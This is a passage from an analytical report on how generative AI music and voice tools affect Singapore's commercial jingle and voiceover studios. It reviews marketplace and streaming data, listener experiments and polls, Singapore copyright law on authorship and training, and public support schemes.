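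*In-Demand Skills 2026* (Liu, Matsuda and Burlacu, February 2026) reported that demand for the most sought-after skills on Upwork remained stable. However, a list of sought-after skills is poor evidence about displacement, because a skill drops off the list when clients stop buying it. Upwork has also reported growth in contracts worth more than US$1,000, according to Creatives Unite. That growth could benefit studios with large clients without helping those that depend on small jobs.

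The rival marketplace Freelancer found rising demand for communicators, designers and video creators in the second quarter of 2025, which its *Humans Strike Back* (2025) attributes to a reaction against "AI slop". The rise may be real, but a count of jobs without a comparison group cannot show what caused it. AI could have caused the same increase by making videos cheaper, and some of the new jobs may involve using AI or repairing its output. Both companies make money when clients hire freelancers, so they have a reason to prefer the hopeful explanation.

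For Singapore, the marketplace studies are probably most relevant to simple jobs that a client could post online, such as narrating a training course. A bank's television jingle normally reaches a studio through an advertising agency, so Upwork would have no record of it. The studies therefore make it more plausible that AI has taken small, routine audio jobs, but they cannot be used to estimate what percentage of their business the studios have lost.

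### What to look for in music libraries' accounts

Library-music companies should face competition from AI early, but their total sales could fail to show composers' losses. Suppose a library earns S$1 million a year from subscriptions and pays 40 per cent of it to composers, based on how often customers download their tracks. It then adds AI-generated tracks, which come to account for half of the downloads. If the library keeps the share for those tracks, composers' payments fall from S$400,000 to S$200,000 while sales stay the same.

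The amount paid to composers would therefore measure displacement better than the library's revenue. It would still need adjusting for the number of composers, since S$200,000 split among twice as many people leaves each with a quarter of the former average.

### AI tracks on Deezer

Streaming services have much better data on AI music, although it concerns a different business. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that the French service received almost 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in April. By June it was receiving about 90,000 a day, and on peak days they made up more than half of new uploads, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). AI-generated tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of listening.

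Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8 per cent across its whole catalogue. Such fraud is typically a way to collect royalties without an audience. If the 85 per cent rate still applied in 2026, genuine listening to AI tracks would be between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all streams. Deezer also keeps these tracks out of its recommendations, so this low share is partly a result of its own policy, and the share could be higher on other services.

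Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reported that nearly 57 per cent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. This is some evidence that people listen to AI music, but one track among hundreds is enough to count, so they may listen to very little of it. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reported that Deezer had detected more than 42 million AI tracks since launching its detection tool.

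The pattern in China looks similar. Tencent Music's AI song tool has produced more than 26 million works with over a billion plays, according to 凤凰网. That averages roughly 40 plays per work. A few do much better. The same article describes a programmer who spent two hours making a song that drew more than two million plays, and who sold the rights for 50,000 yuan.

Upload and stream counts don't measure the loss of advertising commissions. A client who generates a jingle for Instagram has no reason to put it on Deezer, yet that jingle can replace a studio job worth thousands of dollars. Somebody else can upload a thousand generated songs that no one would have paid a musician to write. The AI-generated share of uploads could therefore rise or fall without a matching change in how much work Singapore studios get.

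### A small sector with no public price series

Singapore's studio sector is so small that even a severe decline might not be noticeable in the official company count. If, for example, 50 of the 1,061 music companies in 2021 were commercial studios and half of them closed, the total would fall by 25, or 2.4 per cent. The total changed by more than that in four of the five years up to 2021.

A price survey would have a similar problem. If ten studios each reported ten jobs at S$5,000, the average fee would be S$5,000. One additional television campaign at S$100,000 would raise the average by 19 per cent, although no other fee had changed. The median, which is the middle fee when the jobs are ranked by price, would stay at S$5,000. With so few studios, however, competitors could probably guess who had won the campaign, and that might discourage the winner from taking part in the survey.

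No public series appears to track commission fees for music or voiceovers in Singapore. COMPASS members already register their music with the society, so it could fill part of the gap by publishing the number of new advertising works registered each year. A falling number would suggest that clients were ordering less. The count would leave out unregistered works, voiceovers and all fees.

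## Experiments and polls on how listeners respond

Replacing a studio with a US$10 subscription to an AI generator could prove expensive for a client if listeners recognise the jingle as AI and think less of the brand. Researchers have tested whether people can tell AI audio from human work, whether they like it less, and whether advertisements and videos work less well with it. All the published tests seem to come from outside Singapore, and companies that sell advertising or audio paid for several of them.

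### Telling AI audio from human work

The share of listeners who take an AI voice for a person means little until one knows how many take a real person for a person. A fairer measure is

gap = share who call the human recording human − share who call the AI recording human

The gap is 100 percentage points if everybody can tell the two apart and zero if nobody can.

Radio Ink's *Study* (2026) describes a test that the research firm Crowd React Media ran in May and June 2026 with 1,326 weekly radio listeners. Half heard a professional voice actor read two short station announcements, and half heard an AI voice read the same scripts. In the first group, 59 per cent thought the voice was human, compared with 55 per cent in the second. With about 660 people in each group, a four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

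Azerion, a Dutch advertising platform, commissioned a larger test with 3,000 people in Britain. According to ExchangeWire's *AI Audio Ads Match Human Voiceovers; Regional (AI) Accents Amplify Impact* (2026), 29 per cent of those who heard an AI voice identified it as AI, but 26 per cent of those who heard a human actor also called the voice AI.

People also overestimate their ability to recognise AI voices. ContentGrip's *Studio Resonate reveals the real impact of AI voices in advertising* covers a study of 1,300 Americans by Studio Resonate, the advertising agency of the audio company SiriusXM Media. About 60 per cent said they could confidently tell human and AI voices apart, but their answers were no better than chance.

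Listeners did slightly better in academic tests of cloned voices. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that people identified AI voices as AI about 60 per cent of the time, and mistook a clone for the person it copied about 80 per cent of the time. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that clones did not sound more human than real voices, unlike some AI-generated faces, which look more human than photographs of real ones.

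For music, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, used songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit, so the researchers could not pick unusually good or bad ones. They paired each with a song by an independent artist and asked 308 listeners which one was AI-generated. With random pairs, listeners who picked one of the two songs were right 53 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. With pairs of closely similar songs, they were right 66 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent if the songs had lyrics.

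Those percentages leave out everyone who answered "both", "neither" or "don't know", although each pair contained exactly one AI song. Only 57 per cent of answers picked a single song, and 60 per cent of those were correct, so about a third of all answers were right.

People who hear an advertisement are more like the listeners given random pairs, because they have no similar human-made jingle to compare it with. Singing is the most likely sign that a jingle is AI-generated, since the listeners mostly cited vocals and lyrics when they explained their choices. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better than others. A studio owner may therefore recognise at once that a former client's jingle is AI-generated, even if the client's customers don't.

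Newer generators probably make the task harder. *Melody or Machine* played people pairs of songs and asked which sounded more realistic. *Melody or Machine* (2025) converts their choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a lead of D points implies a win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Two of the AI song collections made for the project, from the generators Riffusion and Udio, rated higher than the human songs. The Udio collection also scored 206 points higher than Udio songs from an existing benchmark, which means listeners would prefer it about 77 per cent of the time. Results for one set of Udio songs may therefore be a poor guide to another.

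### Dislike of the sound and dislike of the label

Suppose people give a human jingle 3.5 out of 5 and an AI jingle 3.1, and know which is which. They may dislike the AI jingle's sound, or only the idea of it. To separate the two, an experimenter plays each recording to some people with a human label and to others with an AI label, whatever its real origin. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

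| Recording | Label: made by a person | Label: made by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human jingle | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| AI jingle | 3.4 | 3.1 |

The audio is the same across each row, so the drop of 0.3 from left to right is the effect of the label. The drop of 0.1 from top to bottom is the effect of the sound, since the label is the same within each column. In this example, a client that didn't disclose its use of AI would lose only the 0.1.

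In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) used only AI-generated music to test how listeners' beliefs about its origin affected their liking for it. They made 76 instrumental tracks with Suno and Stable Audio and played 18 of them to each of 178 listeners. Listeners who believed that AI had composed the music gave it an average of 2.88 out of 5 for liking, while those who believed it came from film soundtracks gave it 3.18. Those who expected a mixture of human and AI music, and had to guess which was which, gave it 2.87.

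The label clearly affected the ratings, but it is less certain why. Suspecting that AI made the music may have lowered ratings as much as being sure of it, or the word "soundtracks" may have raised them by suggesting a professional film. After Stammer and colleagues adjusted for listeners' personalities and attitudes to AI, the difference between the film and AI labels shrank to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant. The plausible range was about zero to 0.43, so this result does not show that the label had no effect. The choice of generator mattered more, as Suno's tracks scored 0.59 higher than Stable Audio's.

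Other experiments on AI labels have had conflicting results. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviewed 18 listener studies. In one, 120 people liked identical piano performances less when they thought an AI was playing. In another, 64 people heard AI pop songs under both AI and human labels and showed no general dislike of the AI label. A series of five experiments found that the AI label hurt classical pieces more than electronic ones. An electronic backing track for a phone advertisement may therefore carry less risk than an orchestral theme for a bank.

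*Generative AI-Enabled Music Generation in Marketing and Consumer Response* (Iversen, 2026), a published bachelor's thesis, came closer to comparing AI with commissioned music. Iversen gave the same written prompt to Suno, Stable Audio and a professional musician, then asked people without musical training to rate the results. Suno's track scored significantly higher than the musician's for melodiousness and for following the prompt, but significantly lower for creativity. Stable Audio's track came last overall. Following the prompt is much of what a client pays for, but the survey covered only one musician and one song, so it cannot show how commissioned music in general would compare.

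*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) describes another experiment, in which a participant said an upbeat AI piece "sounded like it was made for an advertisement". The researchers took this to imply polish and emotional neutrality. Those qualities would probably satisfy an advertiser such as a dessert chain, though a songwriter might be hurt by the remark.

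Labels also affect how listeners judge voices. When Studio Resonate told people to expect AI voices, their trust fell by 27 per cent, and it fell as much for human actors labelled as AI as for actual AI voices. After its blind test, Crowd React told listeners whether they had heard an actor or an AI voice. Among those who had heard the actor, 48 per cent then felt better about the clip and 4 per cent felt worse, compared with 25 per cent and 20 per cent among those who had heard the AI voice. This might give studios some encouragement, because clients could gain goodwill by advertising that they hired a real actor.

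### The Luminate poll

Luminate, an American entertainment data company, asks people whether they would be more or less interested in hearing music if they knew AI had produced it. Net interest is the percentage who would be more interested minus the percentage who would be less interested. Schomer (2026) reported in *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* that net interest among Americans fell from −13 per cent in May 2025 to −20 per cent in November.

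Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026) reports that 24 per cent of respondents were more interested and 44 per cent less interested in September 2025. The net figure was therefore already −20, so the whole fall had happened by then. A population with 5 per cent more interested, 25 per cent less interested and 70 per cent indifferent would also have a net figure of −20, but it would be far less hostile to AI music.

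Net figures also make changes look large. One person who switches from "more interested" to "less interested" lowers the net figure by two people. Schomer reported that the indifferent share held steady, so a seven-point fall requires only about 3.5 per cent of consumers, on balance, to switch.

If a is the share more interested, b the share less interested and n the sample size, the margin of error for a random sample is

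1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²) / n)

The margin of error, calculated from September's shares and November's sample of 1,752 people, is 3.7 points either way. May's figure also has a margin of error, so the true fall could be between about two and twelve points. Among the youngest respondents, Gen Alpha and Gen Z, net interest fell from −6 to −16, but those samples had fewer than 500 people each, so the margin of error on the fall is about as large as the fall itself.

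Later polling suggests young people differ widely from one another. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US consumers are ‘more wary than willing’ to engage with AI*, Luminate's July 2026 report found that 13- to 17-year-olds were net positive about AI-assisted content in every medium, while those aged 55 and over were the most negative. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* notes that Luminate did not ask people why their views of AI music had worsened in 2025. Schomer suggested artists' campaigns, fatigue with AI and worries about jobs as possible reasons.

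Listeners' comfort also depends on how AI is used. In November, Luminate found that 42 per cent of music listeners were uncomfortable with AI-generated instrumentals and 29 per cent were comfortable, a net of −13. For a new song performed by an AI voice, the net was −25. An instrumental backing track is therefore less risky for a client than a sung jingle. But Luminate asked about music that people choose to hear, and hardly anyone chooses the music in an advertisement.

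#### What people say and how they react

Adobe found that 58 per cent of consumers would trust a brand less if it used AI voices in its advertisements, and that half preferred music made by people. Adobe sells AI tools to marketers, so it had no obvious reason to want these results.

Blind tests give very different results. In Crowd React's test, listeners rated the AI and human voices within a few points of each other for credibility, authenticity and likability. The firm also asked everyone whether knowing that a station used AI voices would change their feelings about it. 21 per cent expected to feel more favourable and 33 per cent less, a net of −12. Among people who had just heard the AI clip and were then told it was AI, the net was +5. The first question was about a station and the second about a clip, but people seem to predict a stronger objection than they feel.

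The polls and the blind tests can both be right, because people answering a poll know that AI is involved, while listeners in a blind test do not. The polls are therefore a better guide to what happens if the audience finds out. Some of the dislike people express in polls also affects their behaviour. NYU Stern describes research on visual advertisements in which those made entirely by AI raised click-through rates by up to 19 per cent, while disclosing the use of AI cut clicks by 31.5 per cent. If both figures applied to one campaign, an advertisement that got 100 clicks when made by humans would get up to 119 when made by AI, but only about 82 if the use of AI were disclosed.

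### Whether the advertisement works less well

Clients care more about whether listeners remember the brand and buy something than about whether they can spot AI. Most voice tests found little difference between AI and human voices on these measures, with one large exception.

| Who ran or paid for the test | Listeners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Azerion, an advertising platform | 3,000 in Britain, divided among several versions | Brand measures rose 3 per cent on average with either voice |
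| Crowd React Media, a research firm | 1,326 radio listeners | Overall appeal of the first clip was 61 per cent for AI and 60 per cent for the actor |
| WPP Media, an advertising group, and partners | 55 in the United States | Purchase intent was similar for both |
| Studio Resonate, an audio agency | 1,300 in the United States | Human voices produced 24 per cent more brand attraction and 23 per cent more trust |

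The results may disagree because the studies used different methods. Studio Resonate used implicit tests, which try to capture gut reactions instead of considered answers, and it invented brands so that listeners had no existing opinion of them. Azerion used two household names, whose reputations could easily outweigh a slightly flat reading. Each sponsor's result also matches its interests. Azerion sells automated advertising, and Studio Resonate, as an agency that produces audio, has reason to defend human voices. Crowd React's result is useful partly because the company seems to have less at stake, though it tested only routine announcements and used only one actor.

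The WPP study is too small to be conclusive. Nwankwoala and Scroope report in *AI Voices in Audio Ads* that participants gave higher ratings to voices they believed were human. Prejudice against AI voices could explain this, but people may also decide that a voice is human because they like it.

In Azerion's test, 33 per cent of people who heard an AI voice with an accent from their own region, such as Geordie or Welsh, would recommend the brand, against 10 per cent of those who heard a neutral human voice. The test did not include a human actor with a regional accent, so the improvement may have come entirely from the accent. PPC Land (2026) adds that the researchers used a 90 per cent confidence level, which lets more chance results through than the usual 95 per cent.

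#### Music behind pictures

Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025), in *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media*, showed 88 people in Spain 14 video clips of up to 23 seconds, including an advertisement for ice cream. One group heard human-made film music, and two groups heard music from Stable Audio. All three groups found the clips about equally pleasant, averaging 5.4 to 5.5 on a nine-point scale. The two AI groups found them more arousing, averaging 5.4 and 5.6, compared with 4.9 for the film music group. Viewers also thought the AI music made from detailed prompts fitted the pictures slightly better than the film music did.

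The researchers used ChatGPT to choose film music from an existing database, picking the pieces whose emotional ratings best matched each video, which resembles searching a music library. A composer who had watched the ice-cream advertisement and written music to fit its cuts might well have beaten both. Fišer and colleagues plan to work with composers in future.

Iversen measured behaviour by running the same advertisement on Facebook and Instagram with either an AI track or a royalty-free one, and found no significant difference in the share of viewers who clicked. This comparison, too, was with library music. Small effects are also hard to detect from clicks. If 1 per cent of viewers normally click, an advertiser needs about 160,000 views of each version to reliably detect a rise to 1.1 per cent, and some of those viewers will have the sound off.

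Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) describes a comparison of human-made and AI-generated advertisements for ten brands, including Visa and H&M. The AI advertisements fell short on sales impact, even though only 13 per cent of people who saw one were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it. The same share thought the same of the human-made ones. Because whole advertisements differed, the weakness could lie in the pictures or the script rather than the sound.

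### A thirty-second advertisement in Singapore

The music tests are already out of date. Fišer and colleagues made their soundtracks in early 2024, Stammer and colleagues used Suno 3.5, and the songs in the Brazilian test date from February 2025 or earlier. Suno has since released v6. If anything, the results probably underestimate what a client can now generate.

Better voice models help a Singapore client only if they cover the right accents. No published test appears to have compared AI and human advertising voices in Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), Malay, Tamil or Singapore Mandarin. A stock Mandarin voice could sound perfectly human but have a Beijing accent. Listeners would notice a voice stumbling over "Ang Mo Kio", the name of a large housing estate, more quickly than anything in the British or American scripts, just as people noticed the wrong flags in the National Day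 material.

Azerion's accent result suggests that a local voice is worth having, but it doesn't show whether an actor or a model should provide it. *It's not a representation of me* (2025) offers part of a method for finding out. The researchers generated 58 English voices with ElevenLabs and Speechify, another voice company, and asked 307 people to judge voices with accents like their own. Singaporeans could judge generated voices in each local language the same way, with local actors as the comparison.

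For music, the nearest evidence from Asia is a Japanese pop experiment in He and Sun's review. Its 101 listeners struggled to tell AI music from human music but judged the human excerpts more emotionally intense. None of these experiments tested a jingle with a sung brand name, or played an advertisement dozens of times over several weeks, as a real campaign might. Commissioned music may be worth its fee because it helps people remember the product. Iversen cites a 1990 study in which music written for an advertisement improved product recall more than parodies or original versions of hit songs did.

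A good test of voices in Singapore would need four versions of each advertisement, with a human and an AI voice each reading it in a local and a neutral accent. It would need about 400 listeners per version to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points, such as 50 per cent against 60 per cent who would recommend the brand. That is 1,600 people for one language and 6,400 for all four of English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, which is more than twice the size of Azerion's sample.

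## What Singapore's law and government documents say

A generated jingle that listeners like as much as a commissioned one may still be worth less to the client if a rival can use the same tune. The dessert chain can stop a rival from doing so only if it owns a copyright in the jingle. The music services' terms cannot settle whether it does, because a company can transfer only rights that exist.

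*Reform of Copyright Subsistence in Light of Generative AI*, a February report by the Singapore Academy of Law (2026), concluded that a person who prompts an AI model can be the author of the result, and that Singapore does not need a new law on the point. The Academy is a statutory body that serves the legal profession, not a court, and no Singapore judge appears to have decided such a case.

### Why a jingle needs a human author

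Copyright protects lyrics and tunes only if they have a human author. The AI model therefore cannot be the author, and neither can the dessert chain or Suno, because Singapore's Court of Appeal has held that a company cannot be an author. The chain can still own the copyright, but only if a person, such as the employee or freelancer who wrote the prompts, created the work.

According to the Singapore Academy of Law, that person must have applied some intellectual effort, creativity, skill or judgement. The effort must also be sufficiently connected to the expression in the work, which for a tune means the notes and not the idea behind them. In the Academy's picture example, "a cat" is an idea, while a request for a photorealistic tabby with green eyes on a sunny windowsill comes closer to expression.

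The prompt "A cheerful jingle for a dessert shop" is the musical equivalent of "a cat". A prompter would have a better claim if the prompt set the rhythm of the shop's name, the chords and the bar where the brass enters, and the model followed it. If the model produced different chords, as Mustango often did, the prompter could hardly claim them.

The Academy thinks repeated prompting also helps the case for copyright. It discusses an Australian case in which the court found no copyright in telephone directories that a largely automated system had compiled. One judge compared such automation to a plane on autopilot. The Academy argues that generative AI is different because a prompter can guide the work through successive drafts without dictating every detail.

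The US Copyright Office disagrees, holding that prompts alone give the user too little control, and likens repeated prompting to re-rolling dice. The Academy answers that Singapore's courts look for a sufficient connection between the person's effort and the work, and have not expressly required control. The dice comparison seems fair when a marketing manager generates twenty jingles and keeps the best one, but it fits less well when somebody reworks the chorus, replaces a line and leaves the rest alone, as Suno v6 allows.

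The Ministry of Law (MinLaw) and the Intellectual Property Office of Singapore (IPOS) have since asked the public what should count as creative input when people use AI. Their *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore’s Intellectual Property Regime* (2026) ran from 26 August to 22 October, and no change in the law appears to have followed by early December. The paper lists acts that might count, including detailed prompts, sustained selection among versions and later editing, but the government has not yet taken a position on them.

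MinLaw and IPOS also report that a Beijing court has accepted repeated prompting and adjustment as evidence of creative judgement, while in South Korea a prompt is unlikely to count as a creative contribution. An AI-generated jingle for a regional campaign could therefore have copyright in one country but not in another.

### The recording as a separate right

A sound recording does not need to be original to have copyright. The Singapore Academy of Law explains that the law protects recordings because of the commercial and technical investment behind them. The recording of a generated jingle might therefore have copyright even if its tune does not.

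The Academy states this as a general rule and does not apply it to generated audio. A court would still have to decide who made the recording when a client typed a sentence and a foreign company's servers produced the file. A client on a US$6 plan has also invested very little, and the law is meant to reward investment.

Even if the right exists, it would probably be of limited use to the dessert chain. Copyright in a recording generally covers only those particular sounds, so a rival could not copy the audio but could hire a singer to record the same notes. That matters for a jingle, because the tune is most of its value, but hardly matters for a background track, which nobody would bother to re-record.

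### What a rival could copy

The chain's position depends on how it made the jingle. These are probable outcomes under the Academy's reading of the law, not settled ones.

| How the client made the jingle | Copyright in the words and tune | What a rival could probably copy |
|---|---|---|
| A one-line prompt, with no later changes | None | The whole song, in a new recording |
| Human lyrics with AI music | The lyrics, and perhaps the tune if the prompts shaped it | The tune, with new words |
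| An AI draft that a studio rearranged | The studio's own contribution | Whatever came from the AI draft, in a new recording |

With the one-line prompt, the chain has little to rely on except the recording. A rival might still hesitate to copy the jingle, because copying it would be risky without knowing how the chain made it. Singapore has no copyright register, and whether a work has copyright generally comes up only if the defendant in a lawsuit disputes it.

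Jack Neo should have copyright in the lyrics of his film songs, but his claim to the AI-generated tunes is weaker. Asking for a lyrical melody instead of a forceful one is a choice of style, which copyright does not protect. The long adjustments he described for his 2026 National Day song might give him a stronger claim. A jingle's lyrics may be much shorter, and if they consist of the shop's name and two other words, they may be too slight for copyright.

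A studio that rearranges an AI draft has the best claim, because other major jurisdictions have also been more willing to protect human editing than prompting. But the protection may be thin. Participants in discussions that the Academy organised thought others would have more room to borrow the parts of a work that came mostly from the AI system. Suppose the model generated the four-note hook, and the studio added new chords, a second melody and live brass. A rival could perhaps use the hook, the part customers remember, without the studio's additions.

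A studio that wants to sell ownership should therefore have its staff write the hook, or at least change it substantially. It should also keep its prompts, drafts and project files, since these would show what its staff contributed. If a freelance arranger is the first owner of any copyright, the contract needs to transfer it, because it does not pass to the client automatically.

### The exception for training

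Musicians also complain about developers using copyrighted songs to train AI. CNA covered these complaints in a video report, *Musicians raise concerns over use of copyrighted songs to train AI models*, on 9 June 2026.

Singapore's law is unusually friendly to developers on this point. Since November 2021, the Copyright Act has allowed people to copy works and recordings for "computational data analysis" without the owner's permission. This includes using a work as an example to improve a computer program. Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception* (2026) sets out five conditions:

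- The developer makes the copy for this analysis, or to prepare the work for it.
- The developer does not use the copy for any other purpose.
- The developer does not supply the copy to anyone else, except to verify the results or for collaborative research.
- The developer has lawful access to the material.
- The material is not itself an infringing copy, although there is an exception for developers who did not know that it was.

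None of the five involves paying or telling the composer, so a developer in Singapore that bought a legitimate download of a song could apparently train a model on it without doing either.

#### Whether it covers commercial music models

Whether the exception covers commercial use is easier to settle than the rest of the dispute. The minister who introduced the law told Parliament in 2021 that the exception would apply in both commercial and non-commercial contexts, and the Act has no condition limiting it to either. Shook Lin & Bok's *Singapore’s Creative Industry grapples with GenAI* (2026), a law firm's note, gives the same interpretation.

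It is less clear whether the law covers generative models. Some people argue that Parliament never meant it to, because it came into force a year before ChatGPT was released. Others say that a developer who copies songs to generate music has a purpose beyond analysis. The minister also said that computational data analysis "does not make use of the expressive nature of the works". That is hard to reconcile with a music model, which is only useful if it learns how melody, harmony and singing fit together.

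The Singapore Academy of Law concluded that the wording of the Act should prevail over the minister's inconsistent remark, since the Act does not limit developers to a work's unprotected facts. In August, MinLaw and IPOS wrote that the exception is meant to cover generative AI, and that training a model is a separate use from what the model later produces. They still asked whether the Act needs a clearer statement.

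The exception therefore probably covers training a commercial music model, but Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a legal guide, notes that Singapore's courts have not tested the exception's limits.

The Singapore Academy of Law (2026) reached a similar view in a companion report, *Reform of Copyright Infringement in Light of Generative AI*. It noted that developers benefit because the exception, unlike the more general defence of fair use, does not require them to show how their copying affected the market for the songs. Proof that generated music had cut the value of a composer's catalogue would therefore make no difference under the exception.

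The exception covers only copying done in Singapore, which makes it less important to the studios. If an American company trains its model in the United States, American law determines whether the training was legal. The exception matters most to developers who train in Singapore, and Wubble, the best-known local developer, says it pays for its training recordings anyway.

#### What studios can do to keep their recordings out

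If a studio's contract forbids clients from training AI on its music, the Copyright Act makes that clause void to the extent that it restricts the exception, directly or indirectly. The same could apply to a voice actor's contract, because a reading of a literary work can be a protected performance and the exception also covers recordings of protected performances. The exception deals only with copyright and performers' rights, so other laws may still restrict voice cloning.

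SIIA, a trade association whose members license information for AI models, objected to this part of the law because it wanted owners to be able to control the use of their material through licences (SIIA, 2024). Supporters of the rule answer that owners could otherwise use contracts to cancel the exception.

Owners can still control access. A developer who gets around a paywall loses the protection of the exception. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's note on access controls, reports that the government turned down technology companies that wanted permission to do so. The Act also gives breach of a database's terms of use as an example of unlawful access. The Singapore Academy of Law doubts that this example has legal force by itself, because breaking a contract is not normally a crime, and it recommends an amendment to settle the matter.

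These safeguards suit a newspaper archive or a music library better than an advertising studio. A studio can restrict access to its separate vocal and instrumental tracks, but the finished jingle has to be public to reach an audience. A website's robots.txt file can ask automated programs not to copy its pages, but compliance is voluntary. The government wants to keep it voluntary because, it argues, technology changes faster than legislation.

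#### COMPASS and the developers

In July 2025, Edmund Lam of COMPASS told The Straits Times that AI developers should label and disclose the copyrighted works they use, credit the creators and open their databases of training materials to the public. COMPASS was also preparing guidelines on copyright, credit and royalties for works made with AI.

Disclosure would help composers sue developers over copied songs. The person suing usually has to show that the defendant had access to the song, and a public list of training material would provide that evidence. Credit is harder to arrange, because a thirty-second jingle from a model trained on a million songs draws on nearly all of them, perhaps without an identifiable contribution from any one. Dorien Herremans, one of Mustango's developers, told the newspaper that her laboratory was working on plagiarism detection and musical fingerprinting,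 which might eventually narrow the list of songs to credit.

Disclosure and credit don't provide any payment, but both would make it easier to ask for it. The August consultation contains no proposal to make developers publish what they train on.

Developers' main argument for the exception is that it gives them legal certainty. BSA, the global software industry's trade group, backed the exception before Parliament passed it. In Asia IP's *Computational data analysis exception in Singapore’s Copyright Act 2021 a game changer*, BSA's Troncoso said that many promising uses of machine learning depend on material that may be under copyright. Singapore had few court decisions on fair use, so researchers could not be sure what it allowed. The government has also said that gaps in the data could make the results less accurate or more biased. This argument has some merit for music, since a model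 trained without Malay or Tamil songs would be of little use for a Singapore festive campaign.

But developers could have certainty and still pay composers. Suno trained v6 on licensed data, which suggests that a large company can get enough music by paying for it. A start-up might find this much harder. Studios could lose jingle work to an AI generator just as easily whether or not its training data was licensed, because they compete with the finished tool.

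### When a generated track resembles an existing song

When the dessert chain posts its new jingle, a songwriter might recognise the chorus of an older song. A court can infer copying if the two are substantially similar and the defendant had access to the older song. The defendant can answer that it created its version independently. A short hook could be enough for infringement, because courts consider the quality of the copied part more than its quantity, but a general resemblance of style is not.

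The model may have trained on a song that the marketing manager who prompted it has never heard. In its report on infringement, the Singapore Academy of Law expects that a songwriter who sued the person who wrote the prompt would have to show that this person had access to the song. That should help a client accused of copying an obscure song, but it would help much less if the song were a hit often played in shopping centres.

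In a simpler case decided by a Munich court in November 2025, GEMA, the German royalty society, showed that OpenAI's models reproduced substantial parts of song lyrics when simply asked for them. The court held OpenAI responsible because the prompts were too simple to explain the copying. The Academy suggests that the person writing the prompts may be liable instead if it takes long or numerous prompts to produce the copy.

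The detailed prompts that support a client's claim to own a jingle could also support a claim that the client steered the model towards somebody else's song. An agency that uploads the reference track as an audio prompt takes a greater risk, because the upload is a copy and shows that the agency knew the song.

It is hard to say how often a music model repeats a song from its training data. Neither the British case about pictures nor the German case about lyrics tested melodies. In the British case, an expert compared a model's 3.44-gigabyte file with a training collection of about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times as large. The model plainly could not store the whole collection, but that ratio is an average, and the German case shows that a model can still reproduce particular works.

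MinLaw and IPOS say that the developer, the business that offers the tool and the person who writes the prompt may each be liable, depending on the facts, and they asked the public how to divide the responsibility. Posting the jingle online could be a further infringement. As of March 2026, nobody had brought a generative AI infringement claim before Singapore's High Court, so clients had no ruling from that court to help them estimate the damages they might owe.

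### Who gets public support

On 6 August 2026, the culture ministry (MCCY) answered members of parliament who had asked whether it had studied the effect of generative AI on the arts. Its reply, *Navigating Generative AI in Singapore's Arts and Creative Sectors* (2026), reports that some practitioners worried about their livelihoods and about legal and ethical problems, while others found AI useful for ideas and experiments. It gives no figures for lost work or income.

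The ministry is supporting a research project on AI by the Institute of Policy Studies, a Singapore think tank, that may provide better evidence. The institute expects to publish its findings in the first half of 2027, at least six months after the studios spoke to CNA. As a general study of AI, it may not report on jingle composers separately from painters or dancers.

The National Arts Council offers copyright information to self-employed people in the arts and is working with the charity Pro Bono SG to give them legal guidance, including on AI. Its Arts x Tech Lab provides space, equipment and workshops for practitioners who want to experiment with technology.

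In December 2025, Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How listed other sources of help for companies in *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at Asia TV Forum* (Tan, 2025). He acknowledged that people in the media industry feared for their jobs, but said that Singapore, as a small open economy, "cannot insulate our industry sectors from technological changes". He said the government would help workers adapt.

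| Support | Intended users | What a commercial music studio might get |
|---|---|---|
| Arts Resource Hub and Pro Bono SG | Self-employed people in the arts | Legal information for its freelancers |
| Arts x Tech Lab | Arts practitioners | Equipment and workshops, if its work counts as art |
| Two workforce schemes, S$600 million in total | Companies and their workers | Help with retraining staff and redesigning jobs |
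| Talent Accelerator Programme, S$200 million over three years | Film and television professionals and companies | A soundtrack job, if a funded production hires it |

A commercial studio is therefore not excluded from this support, but none of it seems to have been designed for one. The culture ministry's help is mainly for artists and the self-employed. The workforce schemes are open to companies, but a studio with two employees has few jobs to redesign. The film and television money could bring in some work. If productions spent 2 per cent of it on music, they would spend about S$1.3 million a year, enough for some 270 commissions at the invented studio's price of S$5,000. A jingle studio might win few of them, because producers may prefer composers who specialise in film.

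Some of the government's efforts may reduce demand for studios. At the forum where Tan spoke, teams in an "AI Pitch Jam" used generative AI to make short trailers, including the sound, within a few hours. This is useful training for producers, but it also shows potential clients how to make a trailer without a composer, at least for a pitch.

Academic critics argue more broadly that Singapore's policies focus on technical skills and offer too little to freelancers, while the broad copyright exception favours AI developers over the people whose work they use. They also want AI policies to take account of credit for creators and cultural diversity. Their criticism is based on policy documents up to 2024, so it does not cover the newer legal help for the self-employed. Singers can use that help to understand a contract, but it does not replace the recording sessions that studios have stopped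 booking.
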